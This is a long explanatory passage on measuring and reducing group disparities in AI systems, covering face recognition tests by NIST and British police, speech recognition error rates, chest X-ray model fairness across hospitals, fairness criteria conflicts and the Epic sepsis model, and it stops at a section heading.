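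To compare algorithms, NIST sets each one's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate separately in 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Region of birth is an imperfect proxy for race. Each comparison pairs two different people from the same group, who are harder to tell apart than random strangers.

In the March 2025 results, the most accurate algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists puts the ratio between these rates at 358. It also reports that, on average across the ten most accurate systems, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65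 as for those aged 20 to 35.

An algorithm can rank first for accuracy and still treat groups very unequally, but high accuracy doesn't require unequal treatment. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups for an algorithm that ranked fourth for accuracy on several of NIST's photograph sets, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of eight companies' algorithms. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the ratios for region, sex and age, SenseTime's had widened, and results for the other four were mixed.

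Grother's slides show most clearly how widely error rates vary between algorithms. They compare 38 algorithms that searched a collection of visa photographs for people photographed at a border. Each algorithm's threshold was one at which about 2 in every 1,000 searches for Eastern European women produced a false match. At that threshold, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 1 search in 1,600 with one algorithm and about 2 in 5 with another. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about a particular product from a claim about the level of bias in face recognition as a whole.

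The largest ratios are uncertain because mislabelled identities may be more common in some countries' records, and cameras and lighting also differ. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. Vendors have an interest in reporting small differences, but NIST's photographs also differ from those of any particular customer.

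### From one comparison to a whole database

A police search compares one face with everyone in a database, called the gallery. If each comparison has a false match rate FMR, and the gallery holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR, when N × FMR is small

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino can expect five false matches daily.

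The gap in false matches between groups also depends on the make-up of the gallery. Suppose the gallery has 20,000 people from group A, whose members falsely match one another at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from group B, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. (Matches between the groups are rare enough to ignore.) On average, 1,000 searches for people from group A will produce about 200 false matches, and 1,000 searches for people from group B will produce about 8. The algorithm's hundredfold gap in error rates becomes a 25-fold gap in false matches because group A has a quarter as many people in the gallery. If group A were the larger one, the gap would exceed a hundredfold.

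Some algorithms adjust their scores so that false matches hardly increase with gallery size, and the formula does not apply to them.

### Tests of British police software

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. They often search with pictures from security cameras or phones. The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which reported them in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

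The laboratory tested version 5.5 of a software product from the German company Cognitec, using photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. When the volunteer was in the gallery and the laboratory applied no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, a headline accuracy of 99.9%.

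Other searches used volunteers who were not in the gallery, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the results by ethnicity at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Result | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Searches with a false positive | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | Searches with a false positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | Searches that found the right person | 91% | 98% | 87% |

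At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but left a gap between groups in how often the software found the right person. Equalising one kind of error may not equalise the other, a problem that also arises with chest X-rays.

Police chiefs had to choose between these errors. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Nobody has published how many of the lost possible matches were correct, so we can't judge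 whether the reversal made sense.

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the gallery, and that it wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". Trained officers check every candidate, and police must look for other evidence before acting. These checks help, but officers may miss the software's mistakes because people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and worse when the faces are of another race. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the problem earlier. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial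 recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. On the same photographs, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the algorithm made no errors of either kind in any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, results differed between groups, and the algorithm found the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. For a March 2026 test of Corsight's live face recognition software, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. The published summary does not report the same for a threshold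 of 50, which the laboratory also considered.

Idemia's perfect score is good evidence that its algorithm is the better one, but weaker evidence that it will make no errors in use. The test photographs were mostly sharp, and the national database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If false matches grow in proportion to the size of the gallery, as in the casino example, errors too rare to appear in the test could become regular in use. The Home Office says it will monitor the new service and can change the settings.

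### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers also make more errors for some groups, and here researchers have been able to say more about why. The usual measure is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "she had been working late all week" and the software writes "she had been walking late week", the transcript has one wrong word and one missing word out of seven, a word error rate of 29%.

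*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using recordings matched on the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%, and Black women had a rate of 30%. The software got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

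Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate for both groups, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. A customer choosing between these two would have picked Microsoft's for either group. But Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was higher than Apple's for white speakers, so the ranking of the systems carried over from one group to the other better than their error rates did.

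Speech recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which identified the speaker's sounds, with a language model, which judged which sequences of words were likely. If Black speakers' grammar or vocabulary had caused their higher error rate, their sentences should have been harder for language models to predict. Koenecke and colleagues tested several publicly available language models and found that Black speakers' sentences were easier to predict than white speakers'. When they compared short phrases that both groups had said in identical words, the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers. This suggests that the problem lay in the acoustic model, probably because its training data included too few Black speakers.

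The identical phrases rule out a difference in wording but not in recording. Separate research projects recorded the Black speakers, who came from North Carolina, Washington DC and New York State, and the white speakers, who came from California. But among the Black speakers, errors increased with the use of features of African American Vernacular English, which a difference between the projects' microphones would not explain. All five companies have since released newer recognisers, so the 2020 error rates are not a guide to current ones. A buyer can still use the same method by having speakers from each group read the same sentences into the same microphone.

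### How small can a group be?

Sampling error is larger for a single group than for the whole test set, because the group has fewer people. For an accuracy of p on n independently sampled people, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). The table applies this formula to an accuracy of 90%. The last column gives the margin for the gap between two groups of the same size, which is wider because both accuracies are estimates.

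| People in the group | Margin for the group | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±11.8 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.6 points |
| 5,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.2 points |

Gender Shades included about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's error rate of 34.7% for them has a margin of about 5.7 percentage points. That sample is large enough to show that the rate differs from the 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, because the gap is so large. But only about 27 of the South African parliamentarians were lighter-skinned women, and all three systems classified every one correctly. The same formula would give a margin of zero for this group, which can't be right. When there are no errors in a sample of n, a better rule is that the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 11%.

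The British tests also involved only 60 Black women, each of whom supplied roughly ten photographs for the searches that tested for false positives. A rate of 9.9% means about 58 false positives in nearly 600 searches. These could have come from most of the 60 women, or from six who happened to resemble somebody in the gallery. As with patches from the same tumour slide, ten photographs of one person give much less information about the error rate than photographs of ten people.

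Wilding and Boffey report the much-quoted finding that, at certain settings, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. For the 82 white women in the test, that implies about one false positive in 800 searches. A second false positive would have halved the ratio, and having none would have made it infinite. The test leaves little doubt that Black women fared worse, but it does not establish whether the ratio is nearer 30 or 300. The National Physical Laboratory used the same 401 volunteers to test software from Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight, and in an earlier test of software from NEC, so anything unusual about the 60 Black women affects all four results.

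Each additional characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, six skin types and six countries would divide the 1,270 parliamentarians into 72 groups averaging 18 people each. For a margin of error of three percentage points at 90% accuracy, each group needs about 385 people, so 1,270 people are enough for three equal groups, or four with a slightly wider margin. If the groups are unequal, the smallest one determines how large the test set must be. A test set with IJB-A's mix of people would need about 8,700 faces to include 385 darker-skinned women.

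### Searching many groups for a gap

Even with enough people in each group, comparing many groups will turn up gaps that are due to chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in k independent tests is then 1 − 0.95^k.

| Groups tested | Chance of at least one false alarm |
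|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The lowest score among many groups is misleading because it partly reflects chance. Suppose a system is exactly 90% accurate for each of 50 groups, and the test set has 50 people from each. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 80%. The ratio of NIST's highest false match rate to its lowest, out of 50 groups, also exaggerates the disparity somewhat, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. However, NIST makes over a billion comparisons, and chance cannot explain a ratio in the hundreds that recurs in similar form across algorithms.

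A simple way to reduce false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 groups, a difference then counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large at most 0.1% of the time. This prevents most false alarms but misses more real gaps, since the margin of error for a group of 50 people grows from 8.3 points to about 14. It is often better to choose a few groups in advance, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, or to search for gaps in one half of the data and test only the suspicious ones on the other half.

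Small error counts also make reports from actual use hard to interpret. According to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database, London's Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts from live face recognition in 3.1 million images, and eight of the people were Black or from another ethnic minority. If half of the people who walked past the cameras belonged to these groups, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve them by chance about 5% of the time. This result justifies collecting more data, but it is too weak to establish whether the software is biased.

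Finding no statistically significant difference between groups does not prove that a system is equally accurate for them. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant. This makes a smaller test easier to pass, because it can detect only large differences. A safer rule would set the largest acceptable gap and require the whole margin of error around the measured gap to fall within that limit. To show that two groups with 90% accuracy differ by less than two percentage points, a test would need at least 1,700 people in each group.

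## Chest X-ray models: does fairness carry over to another hospital?

A developer who finds that a model makes more errors for one group can retrain it until the error rates are equal, but they may not stay equal when another hospital uses the model. Chest X-rays are a good test case because several hospitals have published large collections that record patients' age and sex, and two also record race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy carried over to other hospitals but its fairness often did not (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024).

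### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already shown, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, how much a chest X-ray model can depend on where an image comes from. They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept images from Indiana for an outside test. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives each network's AUC.

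| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but no more than 0.805 within either hospital. Pooling adds pairs of images from different hospitals, which are easy to rank correctly because about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH.

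A program could ignore the lungs and score every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. For a random image with pneumonia and a random one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, in which case the program ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half correct. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

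A network can easily learn to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was wrong for only 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

To test whether this affected the diagnosis, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided.

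| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, AUC rose at the two training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a misleading AUC of 0.931 at those hospitals, but it still had the highest AUC in Indiana, so its lead may have been real.

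The problem remains even when a model is developed and used at a single hospital. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### Race in the image and missed illness

If a network can use the hospital as a shortcut, it might also use a patient's age, sex or race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, although radiologists generally consider it impossible to identify race from these images.

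Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks recognised a patient's race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The networks could still recognise race when the researchers removed bone-density information, and in most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. The information was not confined to one part of the image, so a developer cannot remove it by cropping.

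The result may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested ultrasound videos of the heart and found that race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions. The networks seemed to predict race by detecting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues examined diagnostic errors directly in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Their models predicted individual diseases and also the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of those diseases. A false positive for this label means that the model called an ill patient healthy, and that patient might wait longer to see a doctor.

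Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on X-rays from Boston, Stanford and NIH separately, and on all 707,626 images combined. In the Boston data, the models missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They also missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the NIH data, they missed illness most often in men and in patients over 80, but the over-80 figure came from only 37 images. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels may repeat any bias in the original diagnoses.

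In most cases, the groups whose illness was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards calling these patients healthy, because random noise would have increased both kinds of error. But the cause could simply be the use of one decision threshold for groups whose scores differ.

Suppose a model gives healthy patients in group A an average score of 0 and ill patients an average of 2, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1. With a threshold of 1, it misses 16% of the ill and falsely flags 16% of the healthy. If every score in group B is half a point lower, the same threshold misses 31% of the ill in that group and falsely flags 7% of the healthy. The model's AUC is 0.92 in both groups, so it separates ill from healthy equally well in each.

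Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, each of which detected one disease or other finding. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups in either the Boston or the Stanford data. False alarm rates differed significantly between groups for 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. Per 100 X-rays without the finding, the median model gave 12 more false alarms in the group with the most than in the group with the fewest in Boston, and six more at Stanford. Differences in missed findings were not significant at either hospital.

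These results suggest checking the threshold before retraining the model. They don't prove that the models separate ill from healthy patients equally well in every group, because in Boston the test would typically have missed an AUC gap smaller than about 0.08.

Separate thresholds for each group could reduce the gap, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections. Thresholds estimated from small groups are unreliable, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds. People may also report their race differently at different times.

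### Training for the worst-served group

Another remedy is to change what training aims for. A network's loss on an example is a number that measures how far its answer is from the correct one. Standard training minimises the average loss over all n examples:

standard objective = (1 ÷ n) × sum of the losses on all examples

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which did not help the tumour detectors, minimises the largest group average instead. If group g has n(g) examples,

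group DRO objective = largest, over all groups g, of (1 ÷ n(g)) × sum of the losses in group g

The average loss can't exceed the largest group loss, whatever the mix of groups, just as overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy. During training, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses so that they influence the network more.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, the bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. The objective alone was not enough, because a large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves nothing for group DRO to improve. On a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. A much stronger penalty against overfitting raised it to 86.7% with group DRO but lowered it to 37.8% with standard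 training, because the network could no longer fit every image and fit the rare group poorly.

Small groups are also easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues added C ÷ √n(g) to each group's loss, where C is a constant the developer chooses. This gives small groups more weight in training. The table gives the Waterbirds results with the best settings found for each method.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
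|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by almost 28 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.5. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up only 1.2% of the training images. A 28-point gain on a group of that size raises the average by about 0.3 points, so a loss of 0.4 points on all the other images is enough to cancel it. Average accuracy also falls because the method relies less on the background, which correctly identifies most of the birds.

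The method has worked less well on chest X-rays. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine training methods, and none beat simply balancing the groups in the training data. One likely reason is that the worst-served groups in Waterbirds and in the X-ray data have different problems. In Waterbirds, that group's images have misleading backgrounds, which a network can learn to ignore. The X-ray models had their lowest AUC among older patients, whose images may be harder to read, and giving those images more weight in training does not fix that.

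### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness achieved by such methods lasts when the hospital changes. They used six collections of chest X-rays.

| Collection | Location | Images | Labelled "no finding" | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 53.8% | No |
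| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | – | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | No |

They trained their main models on the Boston images and tested them on new images from Boston (ID) and on the other five collections combined (OOD). The four tasks were to predict "no finding" and to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. For each task, they tried to equalise error rates across groups defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. Combining these with six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds gave 3,456 models.

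Yang and colleagues measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients that a model missed. They compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men. Besides standard training, they tried equal sampling of groups, averaging the network's weights over the course of training, group DRO, and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. In DANN, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and training changes those features until the prediction fails.

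In Boston, models trained in the standard way had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. In detecting enlarged hearts, the gap between the oldest and youngest patients was about 20 points, and group DRO and DANN could close it with little loss of AUC. A developer who tested only on Boston patients would have concluded that these methods had fixed the gap.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC at the other hospitals, for every combination of task and characteristic. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere varied much more, from 0.98 to −0.50. It was highest for detecting fluid around the lungs when groups were defined by age, where the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. It was lowest for detecting collapsed lungs when groups were defined by sex and race together, where models that were fairer in Boston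 tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and weakly positive in three more.

So fairness and generalisation are separate properties. A model can keep its accuracy in a new hospital and lose its fairness, because the fairness gap depends on how much each group's error rate changes:

new gap between groups 1 and 2 = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

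If both groups' error rates rise by ten points, the model is less accurate but no less fair. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model trained at Stanford classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The overall error rate barely reflects such a gap, and testing at Stanford could not have revealed it.

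The contrast between accuracy and fairness may be somewhat exaggerated, because the fairness gaps, unlike AUC, depend on a threshold. Part of the failure could therefore come from where each group's scores fall relative to that threshold. The results for race also depend on a single outside dataset, Stanford's, because the other four do not record race.

A developer without data from the new hospital has to choose a model using results from the original hospital. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for making this choice, considering only models whose AUC was close to that of the best standard model. For 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic, they compared each rule's choice with the fairest model they could have picked with access to the new data.

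Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This information was measured by how accurately a simple classifier could predict the group from the features. Among training methods, DANN, which tries to remove this information, had the smallest average gap at the other hospitals. A likely explanation is that a model can balance its errors in Boston while still relying on group membership, and the errors become unbalanced when the relationship between group and disease changes.

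This rule is a sensible default, but it gives the best result only on average. It can also remove information that a diagnosis needs, since some diseases depend on sex or age. Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor each group's results after a hospital starts using a model.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

In Boston, "no finding" models with a smaller gap in missed illness between groups also tended to be less equally calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk are ill. For age, the correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85.

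A similar conflict arises with yes-or-no answers. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. Let p be the share of a group that has it, TPR the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and FPR the share of healthy patients whom it flags. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two equal gives the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

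FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different disease rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows 1,000 people from each of two groups. The disease affects 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, and the model finds 80% of the cases in both.

| What the developer equalises | Group | Correct flags | False alarms | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
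| Predictive value | 1 | 80 | 53 | 5.9% | 60% |
| Predictive value | 2 | 240 | 160 | 22.9% | 60% |
| Error rates | 1 | 80 | 90 | 10% | 47% |
| Error rates | 2 | 240 | 70 | 10% | 77% |

If predictive value is equal, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a healthy person in group 2 is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group 1. If error rates are equal instead, healthy people in both groups are equally likely to get a false alarm, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in group 1. Better training can remove this conflict only by eliminating the errors.

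The formula comes from a dispute about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the software had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same conflict in chest X-rays. Their models were more likely to call an ill young patient healthy than an ill older one. But a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for a young patient, because far fewer young patients were ill. The first comparison matters more for triage because it shows which ill patients the software would overlook, while a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular result needs the second.

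### Equality by making one group worse off

A developer can also equalise error rates by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with a lung-cancer screening system that misses more cases in Black patients.

Suppose such a system finds 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Its developers raise the rate for Black patients to 80% by flagging more borderline cases, but going further would cause too many false alarms. They can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, until the system finds 80% of their cancers too. This second change makes the system miss 100 more cancers for every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

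Software can lower the detection rate in the better-served group without anyone intending it. A rule that two groups must have equal detection rates does not specify how high those rates should be. A program that also maximises accuracy will change its least certain answers, because changing those reduces accuracy the least. In the better-served group, that means changing some uncertain "high risk" answers to "low risk".

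Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that penalise a chest X-ray model for differences between groups. A large enough penalty removed the gaps in error rates but made the models less accurate for every group, which is worse than levelling down. Yang and colleagues closed gaps with little loss of AUC, though their fairer models had lower average precision and F1 scores for "no finding".

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps between groups as a warning sign but object to equality as the only target. They would instead set a minimum for each group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers. Group DRO also does not reward deliberate levelling down, because making results worse for the better-served group cannot reduce the largest group loss. It may still accept worse results for that group in order to help another.

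### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model and train only a small classifier on its features. The foundation model's broader training has not removed the gaps between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, in the Boston data, a model wrongly called ill patients healthy at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

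The starting model seems to have little effect on how error rates differ by race. Lotfinia and colleagues' 117 chest X-ray models used features from nine public image models, some trained on medical images and some on ordinary photographs, and the pattern of racial differences was the same for all of them. This pattern also appeared with 22 image models that the team trained themselves, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. Balancing the data used for this first stage of training is therefore unlikely to equalise the error rates.

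How developers adapt a foundation model can change the gaps between patient groups, but not predictably. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites a comparison of ways to use one medical model to detect pneumonia. A light form of fine-tuning led to less bias than using the model without further training, which in turn led to less bias than adding a simple linear classifier.

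Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, kept the Rad-DINO model fixed and added three different classifiers to it. The most complex classifier, which combined features from several layers, was the most accurate for all eight labels. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the simplest. The complex classifier narrowed the gaps between groups for some labels and widened them for others.

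Another result from Gupta and colleagues conflicts with part of Yang and colleagues' account. Race was hardest to predict from the features in Rad-DINO's early layers, with an AUC of about 0.87 compared with 0.95 for the late layers, but those early features led to some of the largest gaps between groups. This weakens the idea that a model is fairer if it holds less information about race. It does not refute Yang and colleagues' selection rule, because Gupta and colleagues used only the Boston data and measured gaps in AUC rather than in missed illness. A hospital that can label some of its own X-rays should compare the candidate models' error rates for each group at the threshold it intends to use, and rely on the rule only when it has no labels.

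## Hospital risk scores: the sepsis alarm and the care-management algorithm

Unlike the chest X-ray models, which were research projects, these two risk scores were already in wide use in American hospitals when outside researchers examined them. One predicts sepsis and the other predicts future health needs.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognise sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to help. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the patient's record a weight and turns the total into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a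 threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a finished model on data from an institution that had no part in building it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model this way at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The table compares their results with Epic's, using figures from the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* and Patel, Crusco and colleagues' *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

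| | Epic's figures | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Three sites | 38,455 hospital stays, 2018–2019 |
| Who counts as having sepsis | Patients billed for it | Patients who met criteria based on those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity at a score of 6 | – | 33% |
| Stays with an alert | – | 18% |
| Predictive value of an alert | – | 12% |

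Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

### Why most of the alerts were false

The predictive value of an alert depends on the model's sensitivity, its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert) and the prevalence of sepsis. At Michigan these were 33%, 83% and 6.6%. Out of 1,000 stays, 66 involve sepsis and the model flags 33% of them, or 22. The other 934 do not, and it wrongly flags 17% of those, or 159. An alert is therefore correct 22 times out of 181, which is 12%. In general,

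predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The next table keeps the sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence of sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| 6.6% | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 12% | 40 | 150 | 21% |

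An alert at the third hospital is five times as likely to be correct as one at the first, although the model is no better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. At each hospital, an alert multiplies the odds that a patient has sepsis by the same factor, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which Patel and colleagues put at 1.94. Because an alert only roughly doubles the odds, most alerts are false when the odds are low. AUC is calculated by comparing patients who have sepsis with patients who do not, so it contains no information about prevalence. A buyer who knows only the AUC cannot work out how many alerts will be false.

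### Why the AUC was lower than Epic's

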